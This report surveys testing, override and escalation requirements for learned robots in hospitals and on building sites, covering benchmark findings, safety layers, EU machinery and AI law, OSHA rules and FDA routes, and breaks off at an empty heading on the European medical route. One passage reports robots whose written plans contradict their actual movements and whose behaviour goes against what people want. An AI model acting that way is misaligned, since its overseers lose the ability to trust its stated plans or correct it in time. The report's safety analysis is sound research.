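# Testing and human override requirements for learned robots in healthcare and construction

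## Learned robots and the limits of a task test

A learned robot moves according to a model trained on data, rather than instructions an engineer wrote in advance. This model, called a *policy*, turns the robot's sensor readings, and often a spoken or written command, into movements. The usual evidence that such a robot works is a task test, in which people give it a job many times and count how often it finishes. That count may be nearly enough for a robot that sorts parcels, but it is not enough for one that holds a scalpel or drills overhead, because of how learned robots acquire their behaviour.

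In healthcare, the relevant robots are surgical robots, which move instruments inside a patient; rehabilitation robots, which support or drive a limb; care robots, which help people get up, eat or wash; and delivery robots, which carry medicines and samples around hospitals. In construction, they are robots that excavate, drill, lift loads, and plaster, sand or paint surfaces. A learned policy may run the whole robot or do one part of its work. In a laboratory, a learned policy has carried out steps of a gallbladder removal on pig organs.

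### Programs and policies

Many robots do not learn. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learned autonomous robots from preprogrammed robots and robots that a person controls remotely. A preprogrammed robot, such as a welding arm in a car factory, repeats a stored sequence of movements. An engineer can read its program and work out in advance how it will respond to a given sensor reading.

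A learned policy has no such program. Its makers typically begin with a person who steers the robot through the task by remote control (*teleoperation*) while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Each recording is a *demonstration*. Training then adjusts the model's numbers until, given the recorded images, it produces movements close to the person's. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a policy as π(A | o), where o is the observation (images, instruction, the robot's own joint positions) and A is a short sequence of future movements. The policy gives a range of likely movements for each observation, so two attempts from the same start can end differently.

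A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers start with a model that has learned to answer questions about pictures from web images and text, then train it further on robot recordings. According to Kadam and Parsa, the 2024 model π0 was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data, and most recent VLA models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Large VLA models compute new actions only a few times a second. In between, the robot moves based on an earlier image, which may not show a person who has just stepped into its path.

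Nobody can list in advance everything such a policy will do. It consists of billions of numbers whose joint effect appears only when the model runs, and it has no written rules about patients or scaffolding that someone could inspect. Its inputs are camera images, and there are too many possible images to check them all. Training also leaves open which features of an image the robot's movements will depend on. Kadam and Parsa note that policies trained on long histories of observations can come to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action. For instance, a drilling policy might rely on a chalk mark that its trainers always made beside the hole. It would then drill correctly while the mark was there but fail when a contractor stopped using chalk.

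### The working terms

The chalk is a small case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those in which it is used. A hospital delivery robot trained in daytime corridors may have to work at night in a dimmed one with a bed parked across it. A construction drilling robot trained on bare concrete ceilings may have to drill into one crossed by ducts, with dust on its lens. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt et al., 2026), a white paper from a panel of automotive and robotics engineers, lists lighting, sensor placement, maintenance and user behaviour among the differences that make a good demonstration fail in live operation. In one of its examples, a model trained on high-definition simulated images will fail if the real camera delivers only 800 by 600 pixels.

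The first defence is to define the robot's *operating domain*, the tasks, places and conditions for which it is approved. The delivery robot's domain might include the ground-floor corridors and two lifts but not intensive care. An excavating robot's might be trenches up to two metres deep in dry soil inside a closed-off area. This definition helps only with conditions that somebody thought to write down. If a camera is knocked three degrees out of line, the robot is still within its operating domain on paper, but the camera's images may be far outside the training data.

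A *safety function* is a part of the machine whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Examples are the limit on how hard a rehabilitation robot can push a leg and the detector that halts an excavator's swing when somebody walks behind it. Many safety functions work by bringing the robot to a *safe state*, a condition it can hold without endangering anyone. Standing still is often a safe state, but not for a care robot with a patient half out of bed or a lifting robot with a façade panel hanging over a walkway. Stopping is also harder for a robot that walks on two legs, because it has to keep working its joints to stay upright. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls the boundary at which established machinery safety methods stop carrying over to humanoids the "fail-passive gap", and it describes recent work that treats a humanoid's stop as a controlled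 move to the condition of least risk.

An *override* is a person's means to stop, correct or take control of the robot at any moment, such as a pedal that returns control of the instrument to the surgeon, or a wireless stop button on the belt of the worker who directs an excavator. An *escalation pathway* is the defined sequence by which a robot in difficulty pauses, alerts someone and hands over the decision. A delivery robot that cannot get past a parked bed pulls to the wall, pages the porter on duty and waits for a choice of route. A drilling robot that meets unexpected resistance withdraws the bit and sends a picture to the site manager, who decides whether the obstruction is steel or a water pipe. Neither mechanism can replace the other, because an override depends on the person noticing the problem and an escalation pathway depends on the robot detecting it.

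### What pass or fail leaves out

In an ordinary task test, the testers reset the scene to a fixed starting arrangement, give the instruction, let the policy run up to a time limit and check the end state, such as whether the can is on the plate. They repeat this, often a few hundred times in a simulator, and publish the success rate. The method is inexpensive and lets laboratories compare results, and a robot that cannot pass is not ready for a ward. But leading policies now score about 97 or 98% on LIBERO, the most widely reported set of simulated tabletop tasks, so the success rate no longer separates them well. *SPECOLA* (2026) summarises a criticism by the roboticist Hadas Kress-Gazit and colleagues that a success rate gives little information about how well the robot carried out the task or in what ways it failed. For a safety standard, the success rate does not cover four things: changed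 conditions, the severity of failures, what happens after a failure, and whether a person can intervene in time.

A task test leaves out changed conditions because its scenes usually resemble the training scenes closely. A *generalisation stress test* changes the conditions on purpose and measures how far performance and safety fall. The fall can be steep even when only the camera angle changes, as in the LIBERO-Plus simulations.

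A task test doesn't measure the severity of damage because testers look only at the end state. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unsafe success" for a run that reaches the goal but does damage on the way. In one of its simulated scenes, a bottle rests against a coffee can, and the robot is told to move the can to a plate. The policy moves the can, the bottle falls, and the run counts as a success. A safe robot would have dealt with the bottle first. Damage can also happen after the check, as when an object slides off its shelf, so Luo and colleagues let the simulation run for five more seconds once the goal is met.

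Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured how common this is. They ran 24 policies on existing, unaltered simulated tasks, then scored the recorded runs against eight kinds of physical limit, including contact force, tilt of a carried object and displacement of nearby objects. The fifteen policies that finished more than 90% of the tabletop tasks still broke a limit in 18 to 28% of their runs. In the kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of successful runs broke a limit. Policies also rank differently on safety than on success. GR00T-N1.7's completion rate on tabletop tasks was 24.8 percentage points higher than that of the older OpenVLA-7B, but it stayed within the limits in 72.0% of runs, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B.

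Fan and colleagues score how far a robot exceeds a safety limit, because a yes-or-no verdict would treat a contact of 201 newtons like one of 500 when the limit is 200. They divide the excess by a fixed scale and cap the result at 1. For contact force the scale is 200 newtons, so the 201-newton contact scores 0.005 and the 500-newton contact scores 1. Their percentages are not injury rates, since the scenes contain no people and a run counts as unsafe if a neighbouring object is pushed more than 5 millimetres. A movement of 5 millimetres hardly matters for a salt shaker but matters a great deal for a blade beside a bile duct, which is a reason to set the limits separately for each use.

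The count also doesn't show what happens after something goes wrong, since each run starts from a clean arrangement and receives a single mark. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took simulated runs that had gone off course, replayed the movements up to the point of trouble and let a policy continue from there with the original instruction. One policy that succeeded in 98.83% of runs from a clean start recovered in only 48.00% of these. The best of the six policies tested on LIBERO recovered in 64.40%, though its score from a clean start was lower, at 94.17%. Li and colleagues kept only situations from which a reference group of policies recovered between 10 and 90% of the time, which partly explains the absolute figures but less easily explains the change in ranking.

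On a second simulated platform, policies recovered from only 15 to 20% of the situations produced by their own failed runs, while other policies recovered from 58 to 70% of the same situations. Part of that gap arises because the policy had already failed there once. Even so, when a robot is stuck, handing the problem to a different controller or to a person looks like a better fallback than letting the same policy try again.

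A simulated task test usually includes no people, so it does not show whether someone could have stopped the robot in time. The time needed is the total time it takes a person to notice the problem, decide to act and reach the control, and the machine to halt. If the first three steps take one second in total, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 50 centimetres before it begins to brake. A higher success rate does not shorten the time needed, which depends on factors outside the policy, namely the speed limit, the brakes, the position of the button and what else the person is doing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes more generally that task success alone does not establish safety, and that an assessment against standards has to cover the integrated system under its operating conditions.

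### Hazards of force and hazards of meaning

Every limit in the tests above is a quantity that a sensor could in principle measure, but some harms have no such quantity. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of robots that take on open-ended tasks into contextual hazards, misalignment, and adversarial actors. The last group covers deliberate misuse and attack, which are separate from ordinary variation and error. Within contextual hazards, the paper distinguishes physical safety from semantic safety.

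Physical safety has an exact definition. A state x describes the positions, speeds and forces of the robot and its surroundings at each moment, and a set F contains the states that must never occur, such as a collision or a grip above a certain force. The robot is physically safe if x is never in F. Because F can be written down, engineers have been able to build controllers with strong guarantees, and Sinha and colleagues credit this formalism with decades of progress.

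Semantic safety concerns what things are and what they are for. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of a robot that serves peanuts to someone with an allergy, hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, or leaves a blanket on a space heater. In each case the robot may move gently and precisely, and nothing in the geometry of the scene marks the action as dangerous. A hospital robot might similarly bring a cup of water to a patient who has to fast before an operation, and a construction robot might remove a prop from under a floor whose concrete has not yet hardened. Sinha and colleagues judge it infeasible to write out every such rule.

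They do not treat the two kinds as entirely separate. A semantic error ends in physical harm, and judging a physical risk can require knowing what an object is. Cases differ in how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to arrive: a collision hurts someone at once, while the floor over the missing prop may hold for hours. During that delay, a worker with a stop button sees nothing to stop, and force limits and presence detectors do not help either. It does help to narrow the operating domain so that the robot does not make decisions about props or patients' drinks, or to require that such decisions always go to a person. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots which defer too readily can overwhelm the people they call on, and that a robot's own measure of uncertainty is unlikely to catch every dangerous case.

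In their scheme, misalignment means behaviour that goes against what people want even though the instruction was harmless. This includes cases where a robot produces a sensible written plan but then makes movements that contradict it, so an inspector cannot assess the robot by reading the plan alone. The paper relies on examples and contains no measurements, so it remains unclear how often semantic hazards arise in real wards or on real sites. It does show that a robot can be dangerous even when every part works. Feng and colleagues describe older safety engineering as dealing mainly with hardware failures and software faults and later, once robots began to share space with workers, with limits on force and pressure.

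### Why these two sectors are hard

Distribution shift, where a robot meets conditions that differ from its training data, is an occasional problem on an assembly line but normal in healthcare and construction. Patients differ in weight, anatomy, strength and pain, and the same patient changes from day to day. A rehabilitation robot trained on fifty people may next treat someone whose knee bends differently from all of theirs. Building sites change by design as the work progresses, so a doorway may become a wall. Weather changes them too, as when rain turns a firm slope into mud.

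A warehouse robot can pick up a parcel it drops, but many errors can't be undone, such as cutting a duct or drilling through a tensioned cable. Feng and colleagues treat recoverability as a separate requirement because physical actions are typically irreversible. A policy has also seen the fewest examples of these irreversible cases, where mistakes do the most harm. Sinha and colleagues observe that developers mostly collect demonstrations in which an expert succeeds, and that recording dangerous situations may itself endanger people.

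Factories long dealt with dangerous robots by fencing them off. Fences don't work for surgical or care robots, which have to touch the patient, or on building sites, where the layout keeps changing and other trades need to get past.

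## What machinery law and standards require, including on building sites

When engineers cannot fence off a machine, they list the ways it can hurt somebody, fit devices that make each injury less likely, and prove that those devices are reliable. They do not have to prove that everything else the machine does is sensible. This method is older than learned robots, and European machinery law and most international robot standards are based on it. How well they protect people therefore depends largely on which injuries such devices can prevent.

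### From a list of hazards to a safety function

The general standard for risk assessment is ISO 12100, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2010 and has since been revising. The maker first defines the machine's limits (its purpose, users, surroundings, working life and likely misuse) and then lists the hazards within them. For a robot that drills ceilings, these might include the arm striking a worker, the base rolling off the edge of a slab, and the bit entering a power cable. The maker then estimates each risk from the severity and probability of injury, and decides whether it is low enough. If it is not, the maker first tries to remove the hazard by changing the design, then adds guards or protective devices, and relies on warnings and training only for the remaining risk. The maker repeats the assessment after each change, because a new guard can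 create a new hazard.

The list is harder to write for a learned policy because nobody can foresee everything the policy will do. Few people would think to include an entry such as "the contractor stops using chalk".

Many protective devices depend on a control system, and ISO 13849-1:2023 sets out how reliable that system has to be. The engineer considers how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. These factors determine a performance level from a to e, and each level corresponds to a range for the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. At level d, which is common for robots, the range runs from one in ten million to one in a million. A presence detector with the highest failure rate in that range, on a drilling robot that works 2,000 hours a year, would fail dangerously about once in 500 years. A fleet of 1,000 such robots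 would have about two such failures a year.

Engineers calculate these figures from the known failure rates of sensors, relays and processors, with credit for duplicate channels and self-checks. This method works for parts that break at random, but a neural network can give a wrong output with every part intact, and may do so each time it receives a similar image. For conventional software, the standard relies on disciplined development, with a written specification, code review and tests against the specification. Reviewing a neural network's code, however, reveals little about how the network will behave. *Safe machines* (2021), an article from a German journal on workplace safety law, notes that it is difficult to show that a learned model is correct because training data cover only some of the possible inputs. Even after a model has produced a particular output, its designers often cannot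 explain it.

Further standards apply the method to particular robots. ISO 10218, reissued in 2025, covers industrial robots in two parts, one for the robot and one for the complete application, including its tool, workpiece and surroundings. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, including those that carry people or support their movements. ISO 17757, in its 2019 edition, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. It relies heavily on a working area with controlled access, along with obstacle detection, reliable communications and a remote stop. Controlling access is easier in a quarry run by one company than on a city building site where several subcontractors share an entrance.

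All of these standards call for tests of the safety functions and the hardware, but none specifies a generalisation stress test for a learned policy.

### The certified safety layer

The main argument for the method is that nobody has to trust the policy. A separate controller, simple enough to certify, sits between the policy and the motors. When the policy proposes a movement, this *safety layer* checks the arm's speed, force, position and distance from the nearest person, then allows the movement, slows it or stops it. In Sinha and colleagues' notation, the layer keeps the state x out of the forbidden set F whatever the policy outputs.

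This argument is good because the certification effort goes into a short program and duplicated sensors, which engineers know how to check. Developers can retrain the policy every week without touching the layer. Many kinds of distribution shift also stop mattering, because a joint-angle sensor gives the same reading in a dark room as in a bright one.

Engineers can calculate a speed limit for a robot arm working beside a plasterer without relying on the arm's learned policy. They treat a collision as a moving mass that hits a spring. Let M be the moving mass of the arm, m the mass of the body part, k its stiffness and v the speed. The energy of the impact is ½μv², where μ = Mm/(M + m), and the body part absorbs it by compressing until the force peaks at F = v√(μk). The highest permissible speed is therefore the permissible force divided by √(μk). For an arm with 10 kilograms of moving mass,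 a 40-kilogram upper body, a chest stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a permitted peak of 280 newtons, the limit is about 0.63 metres per second. An arm held to this limit stays within it even if the policy mistakes the plasterer for an object. ISO first published this method in 2016, in a technical specification on collaborative robots, and brought it into ISO 10218 in 2025.

The formula assumes a blunt contact. A spinning drill bit can injure someone however slowly the arm moves, so the safety layer needs a detector to slow the arm as a person approaches and stop it before contact. A laser scanner measures distance and applies a fixed threshold, which engineers can certify by the usual route. If the maker instead uses a camera and a neural network, for instance because the scanner cannot distinguish a worker from a stack of boards, the safety layer itself depends on a learned model.

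The layer fails in a different way when the robot drops a load. Suppose a lifting robot holds a 100-kilogram façade panel three metres above a walkway, and the policy opens the gripper too early. The arm is motionless, its force is within the limit, and the nearest worker may be well outside its reach. The panel lands at nearly 8 metres per second, and a stop command cannot stop its fall. Engineers can add a safety function for this case, such as a lock that keeps the gripper shut until a load sensor shows that something else is carrying the panel. The lock would prevent an early release, but not a grip so close to the edge that the panel slips out.

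Live cables are even harder for the layer to guard against. A robot can drill where instructed, at the correct speed and pressure, with nobody nearby, and still hit a live cable 60 millimetres in. Until then, the arm's speed, force and position are the same as they were for the previous hundred harmless holes. The layer would need the cable's location, but site drawings go out of date, and a cable detector would have to be reliable in concrete full of steel bars before anyone could count it as a safety function.

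The layer works when a sensor can measure the danger in time and slowing or stopping removes it. A maker could go through the hazard list and mark each hazard that fails either condition. Unless the maker adds another measure for those hazards, safety depends on the policy's own behaviour, and the argument for not testing that behaviour no longer holds. None of the standards above requires this sorting specifically for a learned policy, although a careful risk assessment might produce it.

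### When European law requires an outside assessment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires makers to carry out a risk assessment much like that of ISO 12100 and to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. If makers follow a *harmonised standard*, a European standard that the EU has listed for this purpose, the authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Makers may also show compliance by other means.

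The European Union clearly considered construction robots when it wrote its machinery law. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, give building sites as the example of the unstructured environments where autonomous machinery is starting to work.

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment alone. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a third party, called a notified body, must assess the six categories listed in Part A of Annex I. Four are conventional products such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components and built-in systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". For a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system, not the rest of the machine.

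These two entries exclude most learned policies because they cover only systems that perform safety functions. A neural network that stops an excavator when it detects a person performs a safety function, but a policy that steers the bucket does not, at least as makers usually divide up the machine. A robot with a learned policy behind a conventional safety layer therefore needs no notified body under these entries, even if the policy copes badly with new conditions. The law in effect accepts the safety-layer argument and leaves hazards such as the falling panel and the live cable to the maker's own assessment.

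The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so the term's meaning is disputed. Nearly all models that manufacturers sell are *frozen*, meaning that their parameters are set in training and do not change in use. Intertek (2025), a testing company that sells assessments under the regulation, argues that frozen models are covered. It says the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from training itself, whether or not training continues after sale.

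The recitals give this view some support. The European Union's reasons for requiring outside assessment are these systems' data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on its data as one that is still learning. The recitals exempt software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen person detector fits that description badly because, although it can no longer learn, nobody programmed its rule for recognising a person.

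The wording of the law, however, suggests that training alone does not make a model self-evolving. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation*, from a French technical reference work, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties that the regulation uses to identify products that need a notified body. If training alone made a model self-evolving, the second property would add nothing. Annex III also refers to hazards that may arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which seems to mean change after sale.

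The wording somewhat favours leaving frozen models out. The safety argument for doing so is weak, because a detector that misses workers in thick dust will miss them whether or not it is still learning. Even if frozen models were left out, some learned detectors would still face special scrutiny, because Part B of Annex I lists devices that detect the presence of persons. For those devices, however, the maker can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

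The European Commission is writing a guide that may settle the question, though it will not be binding. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports in *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that a Commission expert group endorsed four draft chapters on 5 November 2026. These cover protection against corruption of software and controls, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The draft on AI safety functions did not yet have its editors' full approval, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished.

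Article 6 also lets the Commission add a category to Part A of the list without a new law. The category must present a serious inherent risk and meet one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology. Learned robots that drill or lift on building sites arguably meet both of these example conditions. A finding of serious risk would be harder to support. The criteria include whether the injury is reversible, but the Commission also has to consider accident data, and a new kind of machine has few accidents on record.

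Someone who changes a machine after sale has to repeat the conformity assessment if the change is a *substantial modification*. A change qualifies if the maker did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or raises a risk, and it requires either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Retraining that makes a drilling policy worse on dusty ceilings probably doesn't count if nobody has to add a guard or strengthen the frame.

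### What the robot itself has to do

Annex III contains three clauses aimed at learning machines. The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and these data must remain available for one year. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.

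The limit on task and space legally defines an operating domain, but incompletely. It would keep a plastering robot out of the stairwell, but it does not cover light, dust or a displaced camera. The recording clause covers the safety systems, so it may not include the images a drilling policy acted on just before the robot hit a cable. The records also serve only to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. The correction clause is close to a general right of override, but it does not specify how quickly a correction must take effect or who must be able to make it.

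All three clauses apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work at varying levels of autonomy. The dispute over frozen models therefore affects more than whether a notified body is involved. If frozen models do not count as self-evolving, a robot with a frozen policy is also exempt from the requirement that it can be corrected at all times.

Such a robot would still have to meet the requirements for every control system, including the requirement that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Hardly any learned policy could satisfy a strict reading of that requirement. The European Union softens it with a general principle that where the state of the art does not allow a maker to reach an objective, the machine must approach it as far as possible. A maker could use that principle to defend almost any failure rate, as long as competitors do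 no better.

The requirements for emergency stops do not depend on how a machine learns. Most machines must have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode and stops the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Where necessary, it must trigger protective movements, which matters for a robot holding up a load. A manufacturer can leave it out if it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. The emergency stop is a backup to other safeguards and cannot legally replace them.

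The most detailed provisions on human supervision concern *autonomous mobile machinery*, such as an excavator that works without a driver. The machine must operate inside an enclosed zone with protection around the edge, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor, and it must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position, but only while they can see the working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working.

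This is the nearest thing to an escalation pathway in European machinery law. The supervisor must receive an alert about unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention. The law does not specify how a learned policy should recognise an unforeseen situation, and the clause sets no response time or maximum number of machines per supervisor. The supervisor's powers are limited for good reason, because remote steering with a poor view is dangerous. But the limits also mean that a supervisor who sees an excavator digging towards a gas pipe can halt it but cannot use this function to make it dig elsewhere.

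The same annex does set numerical stress tests for mechanical strength. Powered lifting machinery must generally withstand a static test at 1.25 times its maximum working load and a dynamic test at 1.1 times that load. If the controls allow several movements at once, the tester must use the least favourable conditions, usually by combining the movements. There is no such margin for the policy that decides where to grip the load. A lifting robot could pass both load tests without its maker having to show what happens when rain covers the camera.

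### The AI Act and what the 2026 Omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, comes closer to the missing requirements. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

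Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in its surroundings. A dusty lens or a newly built wall would seem to count. But the article doesn't specify a test or limit how far performance may fall. The EU expected technical standards to supply such details, but the standards are late.

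That delay was one reason for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses of AI that the Act lists separately, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Under the original timetable, all the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027.

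The Omnibus also moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B, and Articles 14 and 15 do not. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's provisions on oversight, robustness, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It must do this through a *delegated act*, a detailed rule that it adopts under powers from Parliament and the member states. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards on AI exist, makers may rely on the corresponding AI Act standards.

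EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French organisation that tracks occupational risks in Europe, describes the aim as reorganising the duties without removing them, and notes that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. Industry was pleased, and DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology trade association, estimates that a typical smaller company would save up to €600,000 in first-year compliance costs. That figure comes from a lobby group and does not account for any effect on safety. Medical devices did not get the same treatment.

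The change leaves a gap that may last more than eighteen months. From 20 January 2027 until the new requirements apply, which may be as late as August 2028, Annex III will cover learned construction robots but will not explicitly require them to be robust against changed conditions.

Even then, many learned policies may fall outside the new requirements, which will cover AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. As enacted in 2024, that article covers a safety component, or a product that is itself an AI system, only if product law also requires a third party to assess the product. Whether a robot has to meet the new rules on oversight and robustness could therefore depend on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", which is unresolved.

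The European Union also rewrote the Act's definition of a safety component, which makes a learned drilling policy hard to classify. A non-binding recital excludes systems that serve only automation or convenience, but the binding definition still includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety. A drilling policy automates work, but its failure can electrocute someone, so the definition seems to include it. The policy would still have to meet the condition about third-party assessment, and a frozen policy behind a conventional safety layer probably would not.

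### Standards in preparation

Older standards often treat cutting power as a way to make a machine safe, but a robot that must balance can fall when its power is cut, so it needs separate treatment. ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that stay upright through active control. Without a published standard, the maker of a two-legged robot for building sites has to argue from the general risk assessment that the robot's way of stopping is safe.

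ISO/IEC TS 22440, a joint project of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, deals with AI in safety functions. It builds on their 2024 technical report TR 5469, which sorts uses of AI by how close they are to a safety function. A learned person detector that can trigger a stop belongs to the closest group. A policy behind a safety layer is further away, but it still matters because the layer has to intervene more often if the policy chooses unsafe actions. The report also separates AI that engineers can assess with existing safety methods from AI that needs additional methods and AI for which no adequate methods exist. This would be a sensible basis for deciding what a notified body should examine. But a technical report contains no binding requirements, and the project aims to turn the report's ideas into requirements that an assessor can apply.

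In early 2026, a technical committee under China's industry ministry released a standards system for humanoid robots and *embodied intelligence*, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. It arranges existing and planned standards in six groups: common terms, computing, components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. The system does not set a pass mark, so its value for building sites will depend on the individual standards.

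### What US law requires on a building site

The United States regulates robot safety at work through duties on employers. No federal rule requires construction robots to be certified before sale, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, has no standard specifically for robots. The *general duty clause* of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The American edition of ISO 10218 is voluntary, but OSHA can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard.

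OSHA's construction rules are more specific, and one of them deals directly with the cable. Before work begins, the employer must find out, by asking, looking or measuring, whether a person, tool or machine could touch a live circuit, including a concealed one. Another rule requires the employer to locate underground utilities before excavating. Unlike factory certification, these checks happen on the day and at the place of work. They also work without any safety layer, as long as somebody carries them out.

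Other construction rules fit learned robots less well. Employers may let only people with suitable training or experience operate machinery, and the rules do not make clear who the operator is when a learned policy controls the machine. Competent persons must inspect sites and equipment regularly, but checking a robot's brakes and cables does not show how its policy will behave after workers move the scaffolding.

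The table compares these requirements with the three things a task test leaves out. The AI Act requirements in the table apply to machinery only through the delegated acts due by August 2028.

| Requirement | Text | Trials under changed conditions | Override | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard list and risk reduction | ISO 12100:2010; Machinery Regulation, Annex III | None set for a policy; foreseeable conditions enter the assessment | If the assessment calls for it | If the assessment calls for it |
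| Reliability of safety functions | ISO 13849-1:2023 | For the safety function, not the policy | Sets the reliability of the stop | No |
| Industrial robots | ISO 10218:2025 | None set for a policy | Yes, stops and manual control | No |
| Personal care robots | ISO 13482:2014 | None set for a policy | Yes, stops | No |
| Autonomous earth-moving machines | ISO 17757:2019 | None set for a policy | Yes, remote stop | Partly, through remote monitoring |
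| Task and movement limits | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | No | No | No |
| Records of safety decisions | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | No | No | No |
| Correction at all times | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | No | Yes, with no time limit; frozen models in dispute | No |
| Emergency stop | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.4.3 | No | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Supervision of autonomous mobile machinery | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 3.2.4 | No | Stop, start or move to a safe position | Partly: alerts, with no response time |
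| Overload tests for lifting | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 4.1.2.3 | Yes, for mechanical strength only | No | No |
| Human oversight | AI Act, Article 14 | No | Yes | Partly: people must be able to notice anomalies |
| Robustness | AI Act, Article 15 | Required as an aim, with no set test | No | No |
| Employer's duties on US sites | General duty clause; OSHA construction rules | No, but a check for live circuits before work | Nothing specific to robots | No |

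## What medical-device rules require of robots in healthcare

Machinery rules address the harm a machine could do to the people around it. A surgical robot has to cut the patient, so medical-device law also requires the maker to show that the benefit to the patient outweighs the risk. The amount of evidence required depends mainly on the robot's risk class and, in the United States, on whether a similar device is already on sale. So far, it has depended much less on whether the robot learned its movements from data.

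### Three routes to American patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices by risk into classes I, II and III. It has treated all surgical robots as class II, or moderate risk, according to *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a systematic review by Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024).

Most class II devices that need FDA review go through *510(k) clearance*. The maker chooses a device already legally on the market, the *predicate*, and shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must show with data that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The evidence is mostly non-clinical, such as measurements of instrument accuracy and software checks.

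A new kind of device has no predicate, but if its risk is low or moderate, the maker can request *De Novo classification* by showing that the general rules for devices, plus *special controls* written for this type, keep the risk acceptable. Later makers can use the device as a predicate, but they have to meet the same special controls.

Class III devices need *premarket approval*, for which the maker has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, normally with clinical trials. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, cite a survey of device companies in which the average cost of reaching the market was about $31 million with a 510(k) and $94 million with premarket approval. The average times were 10 and 54 months, but the 10 months were counted from the first filing and the 54 from the first contact with the FDA, so the real difference is smaller.

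Special controls can include the kind of test that machinery standards lack. In 2014 the FDA granted a De Novo request for ReWalk, a powered exoskeleton that helps people with spinal cord injuries walk. The resulting US rule for this type of rehabilitation robot requires clinical testing that accounts for the obstacles and terrain where people will use the exoskeleton, and for how much supervision they need. If the exoskeleton has a manual override, the maker must verify and validate it. The required trial is modest, and the rule sets no limit on how much worse the exoskeleton may perform on rough ground.

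A learned surgical policy would probably not qualify for a 510(k) if the FDA applied the substantial-equivalence test strictly. Suppose a maker takes a robot that surgeons control by hand and adds a policy that sutures bowel. The intended use is arguably the same. But the predicate is safe because a surgeon chooses every movement, and the policy raises the new question of what it does when the tissue looks unlike its training data. The maker would then need De Novo classification or premarket approval.

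Makers can also automate a robot in small steps. Lee and colleagues describe "predicate creep", in which repeated changes across successive 510(k) clearances can produce a far more complex device. A maker might automate the camera, then the positioning of the needle, then a single stitch, and compare each version only with the one before.

### The European route

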